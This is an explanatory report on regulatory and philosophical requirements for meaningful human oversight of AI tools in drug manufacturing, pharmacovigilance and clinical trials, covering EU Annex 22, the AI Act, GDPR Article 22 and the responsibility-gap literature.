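The most specific proposals about human reviewers concern drug manufacturing, so they affect research mainly through the batches that supply trials. EudraLex Volume 4 contains the EU's detailed guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* invited comments on a draft of a new Annex 22, on AI, from July to October 2025. The EMA's working group of inspectors wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a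 network of medicines inspectorates in and beyond Europe. According to Drapeau's *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026), the FDA and the British regulator took part as observers, and manufacturers who export to the EU have to meet its standards wherever they operate.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* deals mainly with critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these, it accepts only static, deterministic models. A static model doesn't learn from new data while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. A frozen model that sorts photographs of vials into "accept" and "reject" could qualify. These properties make it reasonable to assume that the model in use will behave like the one the company tested, but they don't make it accurate, since a deterministic model can make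 the same mistake every time.

The draft explicitly rules out generative AI and large language models for critical applications. A company may use them in other applications, but qualified and trained staff should always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable for the intended use. The draft calls this "human-in-the-loop".

The draft annex is stricter than the FDA was with Purolea. The FDA was willing to let AI agents draft drug specifications if the quality unit reviewed and cleared them. The draft annex would not allow an agent built on a language model to write specifications that inspectors regarded as critical, however good the review.

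Clause 3.3 also uses the term "human-in-the-loop" for an operator who makes a decision with input from a model that the company has tested less than it otherwise would. The description of the model's intended use should then include the operator's responsibility, and the company should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company should also keep records of the process, and the operator may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model.

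Factories already monitor some of their staff in this way. People who inspect vials by eye must pass a test that includes vials with known defects, and retake it periodically. An equivalent test for an AI-assisted inspector would include defective vials that the model had wrongly accepted.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column in Pharmaceutical Online by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes the two clauses as a trade in which the company may test the model less but must document and monitor the reviewer's part in the process. Bhandari considers the human side harder, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

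The trade works only if a reviewer can make up for a model's weaknesses, and a case from the same column shows how that can fail. A European drug company used an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from approved procedures, by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, although some should have been high. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, while this one did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and rated a deviation medium at most when they were missing. A record of every review, as clause 10.5 requires, would have shown a diligent team, but the team could have found the pattern only by comparing many outputs. Other clauses in the draft come closer to addressing this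 problem. They ask companies to monitor whether incoming data still resemble the data for which they tested the model, and to assess any change in how they use the model.

Under Clause 4.3, a model's acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The company therefore has to know how often its staff make mistakes today, and according to Drapeau most organisations have never measured this. The measurement would be useful even if the company rejected the model.

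### The dispute over generative AI

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, Pharmaceutical Online reports. The responses suggested support for allowing technologies such as generative AI in manufacturing, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, the EMA's page about a later workshop.

Drapeau argues that the draft's controls do not fit large language models. The draft calls for companies to keep test cases out of the training data, but a company that buys access to a model cannot inspect what its developer trained it on. The draft also calls for a record of which features led to a decision. When asked for its reasons, a language model generates an explanation that may be plausible without describing how it reached the answer. The model assigns probabilities to words, not to the truth of its statements, so a threshold meant to flag doubtful cases as "undecided" may miss an error to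 which the model gave a high probability. The developer may also change the model without the knowledge of the company using it.

These difficulties could equally justify the exclusion, but Drapeau argues against it by comparing AI systems with people. Human operators also give different answers on different days, and factories manage this by defining the operators' responsibilities, qualifying them for particular tasks and monitoring their work. Drapeau would apply the same approach to a person and an AI system together, modeled on a test that makers of sterile drugs already run. In that test, operators carry out the whole filling process with a nutrient medium in place of the drug, and the result applies to the people and the process together. A reviewer would likewise be qualified to use one version of one system for one task. The test might check whether the reviewer notices an invented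 reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

The idea would produce a measurement, which is an advantage over the many procedures that produce only a signature. But it could be expensive, because the company would have to reassess its reviewers whenever the developer released a material update. Drapeau also concedes the more basic problem that a reviewer sees a finished text with no reliable trace of how the system produced it, and that automation bias makes errors in the text harder to catch.

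The EMA held its workshop on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group met in private the next day to review the experts' comments. The EMA asked whether guardrails (technical safeguards around a model) could reliably prevent or contain invented data and wrong recommendations. It also asked what form of human oversight manufacturers would still need with guardrails in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. These questions suggest that the agency is seriously considering some critical uses of generative AI, but it has not committed to allowing any.

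Annex 22 was still a draft in early November. The inspectors aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to Drapeau's account of their work plan, and the EMA minutes listed publication for early 2027.

### Who checks the oversight?

The CIOMS report on drug-safety monitoring addresses how to tell whether the reviewers are doing their job, which the FDA's draft leaves largely to the sponsor. The report is a consensus among experts from regulators, companies and universities, and it contains rules on when oversight is necessary and how to supervise that oversight.

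Applied to staffing, the FDA's principle means that human oversight should be proportionate to risk. A tool that removes duplicate reports needs less supervision than one used to assess whether a drug caused a death.

CIOMS also wants quality assurance of the oversight. In the liver failure example, a second physician could reassess a sample of signed cases without seeing the tool's marks or the first physician's answers. The sponsor could also insert old cases with known answers and count how many of the tool's wrong marks the physicians corrected. If they corrected almost none, the sponsor would have reason to doubt that the physicians were really reviewing the cases, even if the audit trail was complete.

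If a company decides that no human will be in or on the loop, it should document a risk assessment. This rule is sensible because it ensures that somebody makes the decision to remove people and can be asked about it later. But whether the rule applies depends on which of CIOMS's two senses of "on the loop" the company adopts. If the tool files its own assessments and a physician only looks at monthly trends, the physician is on the loop in one sense and arguably not in the other, so a careful company would write the risk assessment in either case.

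### The Biotech Act and guidance in preparation

The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act in December 2025, largely to make the EU more attractive for developing biotechnology. Multinational trials there wait 113 days on average for a decision, and the European Economic Area's share of commercially sponsored trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023. The proposal would amend the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, and one provision, Article 27e, concerns AI in trials.

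Under the proposal, sponsors would have to assess the risks that their use of AI in a trial poses to patient safety and data integrity, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The EU's data protection authorities endorsed the requirement in March 2026, but asked for clarity on how it fits with the EU AI Act. The proposal would legally require sponsors in the EU to do something that the FDA only recommends to sponsors in the United States. The sponsor is usually a company, so someone inside the company would still have to decide who carries out the assessment and who signs it. Alston & Bird expects the proposal to be adopted in late 2027 or 2028.

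Another article would have the EMA work with the Commission on guidance about AI across the whole life of a medicine. Some of that guidance is already under way:

- For clinical development, the EMA network is preparing a concept paper for public comment, and EMA (2026), in notes of a June meeting with industry, gives 2027 as the target for the guidance itself.
- For computerised systems in trials, the EMA minutes anticipate a mature draft of an annex on good clinical practice in late 2026.
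- For pharmacovigilance, the agency plans a set of questions and answers, a format that it can extend as new cases arise, with public consultation in spring 2027.

From May 2026, the EMA surveyed regulators and companies in human and veterinary medicine to decide what the pharmacovigilance guidance should cover. In early results, respondents ranked human oversight as the most critical topic to address, according to the EMA minutes. This suggests that the existing texts don't give them enough instruction on oversight, but it isn't evidence that oversight works. Industry representatives at the June meeting also asked what inspectors would expect of AI in pharmacovigilance. A company needs to know this before it can tell its physicians how to document a review.

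### Which texts bind and which advise

| Text | Legal force | What it asks about people |
|---|---|---|
| Existing GxP laws and regulations | Binding | Assign decisions to a person, committee, department or company |
| FDA draft guidance | Advice, even once final | Test the human-AI team if a human is in the loop |
| EMA reflection paper | Advice | Company answers for the fitness of its models |
| EMA-FDA principles | Advice | Test the complete system, including human-AI interactions |
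| Annex 22 (PIC/S) | Draft; will guide the interpretation of binding law | Monitor operators and record their work; qualified staff answer for generative AI outputs |
| CIOMS report | Expert advice | Match oversight to risk and check its quality |
| Biotech Act | Proposal; binding if adopted | Sponsor assesses the risks of using AI in a trial |

The FDA's draft will remain non-binding after the agency finalises it. In FDA guidance, the word "should" marks a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. But the FDA decides whether the evidence for a drug is good enough to approve it, so a company that ignored the seven steps would need another way to show that its model was credible.

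Annex 22 will have a firmer connection to the law. The software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026) explains that the binding duties come from EU legislation, while EudraLex Volume 4 is guidance on interpreting them. Inspectors use that guidance to judge whether a factory complies, so a manufacturer that departs from it should expect to justify the alternative.

A sponsor that never tested its physicians together with the causality tool would depart from the FDA's advice but would not break a rule. If a physician accepted the tool's wrong "unrelated" mark, and the sponsor failed to report a liver failure that the evidence linked to the drug, the sponsor would break the reporting rule. The inspector could then ask why nobody had tested whether physicians notice when the tool is wrong.

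## What do the EU AI Act and data protection law add?

Two EU laws on automated decisions apply far beyond medicine and, unlike the FDA's draft or the CIOMS report, are binding. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but this requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and may never cover most of the AI used to develop medicines. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions about people based solely on automated processing. It is especially relevant to choosing which patients to invite into a trial.

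### What the overseer must be able to do

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and on the deployer, which uses it. In the liver failure example, the software company would be the provider and the sponsor the deployer. That tool is probably not high-risk, but the example illustrates what the duties would mean in practice.

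Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about how high-risk systems are designed (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). Paragraph 1 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A reviewer signing off forty cases in an hour is arguably such misuse, so a provider may have to design for hurried reviewers too.

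Paragraph 3 requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, for example by hiding the tool's mark until the physician has recorded a view. It can also specify measures for the deployer, such as having a second physician reassess a sample of cases.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

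- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions. The physician would need to know, for instance, that the developers had used only cases from medicines already on sale.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for a decision that a person will take.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. "Unrelated" could mean that the model put the chance of a link at 2% or at 45%.
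- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. For a tool that assesses case reports, a safe state presumably means that the waiting cases go to a physician before the reporting deadline passes.

These provisions give overseers information and powers but do not set a standard for how well they must use them, so a system could satisfy all five even if its overseers never corrected an error.

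Clause (b) is the weakest. It names a cognitive bias, which is unusual for a law, but requires only that overseers can stay aware of it. A provider might claim to have met it with a training slide or an on-screen warning. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how a court or regulator could enforce such a duty. A system's design and the setting in which people use it both contribute to the bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the Act's focus on providers does not deal with these causes adequately. A provider cannot control, for example, how many cases a sponsor gives each physician.

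Paragraph 5 requires an independent check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act does not require an equivalent check for medical judgements, such as an assessment of someone's liver.

### Who has to do the overseeing

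Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Oversight must therefore go to human beings, not to a department or another AI system. The competence and training requirements suggest that a sponsor could not give causality assessment to an untrained administrator. Authority means that the physician can change the mark without asking the person who bought the software. The Act does not define support, but a caseload that leaves ninety seconds for each hospital record would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

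The deployer can otherwise organise its staff as it likes. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Logs kept for only six months could be gone by the time an inspector asks about the liver failure two years later, but EU trial law separately requires sponsors and investigators to archive a trial's essential documents for 25 years.

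A deployer must be able to show that it made the assignment. According to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not who may overrule a particular tool or what training they had.

Neither article requires anyone to publish the overseer's name. Under Article 26(11), deployers of some high-risk systems must tell people that the system helps make decisions about them, but they don't have to say who oversees it. A participant might never learn who the physician is, although the sponsor must know and an inspector could presumably find out.

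Neither article makes the overseer personally liable. The Act's penalties apply to infringements by "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. Fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. VDE, a German engineering association, quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority". A physician employed by the sponsor uses the tool under the sponsor's authority, so the sponsor is the deployer. An investigator in private practice who subscribed to a tool could personally be the deployer, and would then face the penalties as the business, not as the reviewer. Other laws govern compensation for harm.

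The AI Act therefore adds a duty to choose suitable people and equip them, but they remain accountable under GxP and to their employer.

### The exclusions for research

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to AI systems that the Act covers, and the Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems developed and put into use specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's 2026 marked-up copy of the amended Act). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems before they go on the market or into service. The second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out.

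Article 2(6) covers AI used as a research tool, while Article 2(8) covers AI as the subject of research. *Recital 25* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that the Act should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research, but adds that any other AI system used to conduct research remains subject to the Act. Using a general-purpose chatbot to draft a trial protocol therefore does not make the chatbot exempt.

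It is unclear whether a clinical trial of a medicine counts as "scientific research and development" for this purpose. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA) believes that it does, and that AI tools used solely to develop medicines are exempt. The wording supports this reading for a tool that a company builds and uses only for its own trials. The argument is weaker for a product that its developer also sells to hospitals for ordinary care, because research is then not its sole purpose. EFPIA represents companies that would benefit from the exemption, and even EFPIA is not entirely sure of its reading. Its *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* asks regulators to clarify the exemption's scope, including for clinical trials.

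### When a system is high-risk

A system that the Act covers can be high-risk in two ways. One is through product safety law. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws listed in Annex I, and the product must need an assessment by an independent body before sale. The list includes the EU's regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood, but not medicines law.

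The other way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas such as employment, education and policing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat this list as exhaustive, and developing medicines is not on it. EFPIA therefore argues that most AI tools in medicines research would not be high-risk even if the research exemption did not apply. This argument is stronger than the one about the exemption because it depends only on what the two lists include.

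The exceptions are mainly tools that work from measurements of the body. The European Commission gives the example of a system that records how patients walk, infers their health from it and sorts them into early and advanced stages of disease. This would be high-risk as biometric categorisation. A tool that inferred sadness from participants' voices in a depression trial would probably be high-risk as emotion recognition. Detecting fatigue would not count as emotion recognition, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. If one module of a larger system has a high-risk use, the whole system may be high-risk.

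Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) argues that tools which sort study participants by biometric signals would get no research exemption, because classification depends on a tool's intended purpose. That is right about classification, but the draft guidelines interpret only the classification rules, which do not apply to a system that Article 2(6) excludes from the Act. A gait tool built for a single trial may therefore still be exempt.

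Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class. According to the European Commission's draft, human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight does not exempt them. The provider of a system covered by Annex III can avoid this classification by showing, for instance, that the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and the human's role may help to show this. Simply adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough, and the exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people.

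The FDA's draft takes nearly the opposite approach, because an independent check by a physician lowers the model's influence and therefore the risk rating. This method describes the actual danger better when the reviewer is truly independent. The EU's method is cruder, but it gives companies no reason to add a reviewer just to get a lower rating. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

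### Three tools

A drug company trains a model to rank 50,000 molecules by how likely they are to block a protein, and its chemists make and test the top 100. The research exclusion in Article 2(6) applies most clearly here, because the model has no use outside research. If the exclusion did not apply, the model would still not be a medical device or appear in Annex III, so the Act would not require anyone to oversee the ranking. A bad ranking would mostly waste the company's money. Legal duties towards the first trial participants arise later, under GxP.

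**A trial-eligibility screener.** A hospital uses software to search health records for patients who meet a trial's entry criteria. If the developer built it only for recruiting trial participants, it may be exempt from the AI Act, depending on whether a trial counts as scientific research, which is unsettled. Without the exemption, Articles 14 and 26 still probably do not apply to an ordinary screener, even though it affects real patients. A tool that only compares diagnoses, ages and laboratory values with a list of criteria is probably not a medical device, and Annex III does not mention trial recruitment. The tool could count as a medical device if it inferred the stage of a disease from heart tracings or gait, or if its developer intended it to diagnose patients or predict who would be harmed by the drug.

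**Diagnostic software.** A trial's investigators use commercial software to measure liver damage on scans, and the result determines whether a participant stays on the drug. Software with a diagnostic purpose is normally a medical device. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, device law requires an independent assessment for all but the simplest devices, and the law firm King & Spalding notes that most AI devices are in the classes that need one. The software would therefore normally be high-risk. The hospital or sponsor, whichever uses it under its own authority, would have to assign a competent person to oversee it. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* describes an exception for devices that a hospital makes for its own use.

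The AI Act's requirements also change when the software itself is being tested. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is a set of questions and answers from the EU's medical device authorities. Osborne Clarke reports that it normally counts clinical studies of AI medical devices as testing in real-world conditions. Manufacturers can run these studies before sale without meeting all of the AI Act's requirements, but they must comply with device law, including its rules on ethical review and informed consent. An experimental diagnostic tool may therefore be subject to fewer AI Act requirements than an approved one, though the study's safeguards partly make up for this.

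### The postponed dates

The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The regulation is dated 8 July and has been in force since 27 July.

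The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The Commission's guidelines were also late. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 110 businesses lobbied for a two-year pause.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells at least one copy of a diagnostic program before August 2028, it can generally keep selling that program without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Researchers who start a trial in 2029 could therefore process scans with software to which Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply.

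The amendments also make it less certain that Article 14 will ever apply to medical devices in full. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it can limit parts of the AI Act there, including Article 14 but not Article 26. A separate proposal would go further by moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade association, supports the move and wants a clear timetable for writing the high-risk requirements into device law instead. The EU has already done much the same for machinery.

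### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The AI Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so a patient does not have to object first. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

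These exceptions are narrower for health data. A solely automated decision may use health data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. Researchers often process health data on the legal ground of scientific research, which does not permit such decisions. The GDPR lets countries relax several data rights for research, but not Article 22. A screener that the AI Act exempts as a research tool therefore has no matching exemption from Article 22.

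Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the oversight is meaningful and not a token gesture. The usual test comes from 2018 guidelines by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, and its successor has endorsed them. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation that routinely applies automatic results without any actual influence from its staff is still deciding solely by automated means.

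This test resembles Article 26(2). In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that companies can draw on the GDPR when planning oversight under the AI Act. The GDPR test is stricter in one respect, because it depends on what the reviewer did with the case as well as whether the reviewer was suitable. It does not require the organisation to name the reviewer to the patient either.

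### When the score is the decision

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

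The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant would be unable to get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank could not give one because it did not know.

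Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's screening software scores 10,000 patients for a cancer trial. It passes the 400 highest scorers to a research coordinator, and an investigator checks each of them before enrolment. Those 400 get meaningful human review, but nobody looks at the other 9,600, so for them the score looks very much like the decision. If one in 200 of the 9,600 is eligible, 48 people miss the chance to take part.

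Whether Article 22 applies then depends largely on how much a missed invitation matters. The Working Party's examples of significant effects include decisions affecting access to health services. A patient with advanced cancer and no remaining treatment has a good argument that exclusion from a trial is comparably significant, but a healthy volunteer who misses a paid study of a cold remedy probably does not. The hospital could reply that it owed nobody an invitation, and that without the software its coordinator would have read only a few hundred records. That is a reasonable point about harm, but a patient whose record the hospital scored and set aside is in a different legal position from one whose record it never processed.

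SCHUFA is also an imperfect match because it concerned contracts and a score that one company sold to another. If an outside firm scores the patients and the hospital invites whoever is on the list, the same gap in explanation could arise, although such a firm often handles data only on the hospital's instructions, which leaves the hospital answerable. If the hospital runs the software itself, it can be covered without relying on SCHUFA, because the ordinary test is already whether any human decided about the 9,600. No ruling settles the point for trial recruitment, and a court might hesitate to adopt a reading that also covered simple database searches by age and diagnosis, which are automated processing too.

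A cautious hospital could have the coordinator read every record and use the score only to set the order, but this would lose much of the time that the software was meant to save. Checking a random sample of the low scorers would take less time and would let the hospital estimate how many eligible patients the tool misses, but low scorers outside the sample would still get no human review. Letting doctors refer patients and patients apply for themselves would help more of them, because a low score alone would no longer rule them out.

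## When is human oversight meaningful rather than nominal?

Under the GDPR, a reviewer who merely passes on automated results does not count as human involvement in a decision. That rule protects the person affected by the decision. Philosophers have also asked what conditions a reviewer must meet before it is fair to hold them responsible for what an AI system produces. According to one well-known argument, nobody meets these conditions if the system learns.

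### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly bear responsibility. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. The operator answers for normal operation and the manufacturer for defects.
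3. Nobody can write such a manual for a learning system. Its behaviour depends on data and experience, a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.
4. Society will not give these systems up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

As a result, neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control to be responsible for a growing class of harms. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but liability does not always require fault, so the argument is more convincing about blame than about compensation.

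Matthias gives the example of a neural network that diagnoses lung cancer from images of biopsies. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and a healthy patient receives a frightening false diagnosis. If everyone knew the system's limitations beforehand, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the developers responsible, because they chose the less dangerous kind of error.

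Drug companies buy AI tools largely to save the time of experts they already employ, so an expert is usually available to sign off. This makes one of Matthias's arguments less convincing today. In a footnote, he rejects having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the diagnostic machine is meant for places that have no expert, and a place that had one would not need the machine.

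The third premise is also weaker for a model that stops learning before anyone uses it, because a company can measure how often such a model is wrong. Matthias anticipates this and correctly replies that an error rate cannot rule out a particular error. A sponsor who knows that a tool misses 10% of drug-related events does not know which ones it will miss. But a physician who relies on a blood test is in the same position, and nobody concludes that this removes the physician's responsibility for relying on it.

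### Replies to the argument

Some critics hold people responsible for choosing to use the system. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) summarises the view that algorithms, however intricate, are just human tools. A sponsor that uses a causality tool on trial cases knows that the tool will sometimes be wrong, and can explain why it accepted that risk even if it did not foresee any particular mistake. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without warning of its dangers. He calls this a different point, but it may be the main one for an inspector. The critics' argument is less useful when the choice was sensible, for instance because the tool makes fewer errors than the physicians did. It is also of little help in judging the responsibility of a physician who had no part in the choice.

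*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can take on responsibility in advance, even for harms that are not their fault. A role brings an obligation to guard against a kind of harm, as a surgeon must guard against harm from an operation. Someone with that obligation can take precautions, and has to account for them if the harm happens anyway. They may justify what they did, or offer an excuse, such as a gap in the precautions that they could not reasonably have known about. They are open to blame only if they can do neither.

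The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and that an unforeseeable harm offers no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. Their reply depends on whether guarding against unreported liver failures in general counts as responding to the reasons against this particular one. That seems plausible for a head of drug safety who decided how to test and monitor the tool, but much less plausible for a physician who was only given a queue of cases.

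On this account, several people can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. Baum and colleagues therefore expect an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Their theory leaves open who should pay compensation. It covers one person in charge of one or more AI agents, so applying it to a sponsor, which is an institution with many decision-makers, goes beyond what they defend.

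Others doubt that the gap is new. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a Mars vehicle in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls those who think existing institutions can handle such cases "deflationists", and those who think the gap cannot be closed "fatalists". Drug trials fit the deflationist view. An experimental drug can injure someone in a way that nobody could have predicted, and trials already have insurance, reporting duties and ethics committees for that reason. But these arrangements might work less well if unexplained errors became routine.

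*The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that neither the approach based on answerability nor the one based on keeping humans in control has gained much consensus. It also warns that keeping humans in control can undermine the benefits of automation.

In regulated research, the replies make it hard to believe that nobody at a sponsor could answer for a tool's mistake, and the rules usually name a person or organisation anyway. But the replies do not refute the first premise. If fair responsibility requires control, putting a person's name on a decision does not make them morally responsible for it unless they also have some control over it.

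### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it stood for the principle that people should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply a theory that engineers could also use as a design requirement.

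They begin by denying that being in the loop is enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to control the outcome. Their own account adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which bases moral responsibility on a capacity to respond to reasons. It has two necessary conditions:

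- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. As Baum and colleagues restate the condition, this person must understand the system's capabilities and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

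To test for tracking, one can ask whether the system would behave differently if the reason were different. In a drug's first trial, missing a reaction is usually worse than raising a false alarm, because little is known about the drug's effects. A causality tool that required equally strong evidence for a drug in its first trial and one that had been on sale for twenty years would not be tracking that reason.

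A system can make each small decision for good reasons and still fail to serve the larger purpose. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for a professor. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision, which the professor would not have wanted. A tool for assessing causality in a trial could do something similar by finding a plausible alternative cause for each of six liver injuries. No single assessment would look wrong, but together they would hide the possibility that the drug damages the liver.

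Baum and colleagues, following the philosopher Veluwenkamp, hold that the reasons the system tracks must also be good ones, not just whatever motivates the people in charge. Otherwise, a tool tuned to satisfy a sponsor's wish for fewer safety reports would count as being under strong human control.

An audit trail is not enough to satisfy the tracing condition, because it cannot show whether the person who approved an assessment knew the tool's weaknesses. Someone other than the reviewer could also satisfy the condition, such as the manager who decided where to use the tool. A system might therefore be under meaningful human control even if nobody looks at most of its outputs, and having a physician sign every output might not be enough to establish that control.

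### What the reviewer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole system and the people around it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person who does the overseeing. They assume that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk, and conclude that a person is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option". An option that is merely unattractive still counts.
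- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to see which action would reduce it. They do not need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out. This requires attention as well as freedom, so a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander does not satisfy the condition.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other legitimate interests.

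Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. They summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If they are right, a company that withholds the information or time a reviewer needs makes the review less effective and weakens its own grounds for holding the reviewer responsible.

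All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the context. This makes the theory flexible, but an inspector cannot use it to calculate how many minutes a case requires. Employers also have less influence over intentions than over the other conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with bad or conflicting intentions, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

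Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means an organisation has explicitly assigned and trained these people.

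Under the framework, monitoring depends on whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer can notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. Intervention depends on the overseer's authority, skill and willingness, and on whether the action is feasible at that moment. Several people can share this work. For example, a radiologist might correct one report while a developer watches for a decline in the model's performance and a compliance officer has the power to demand retraining.

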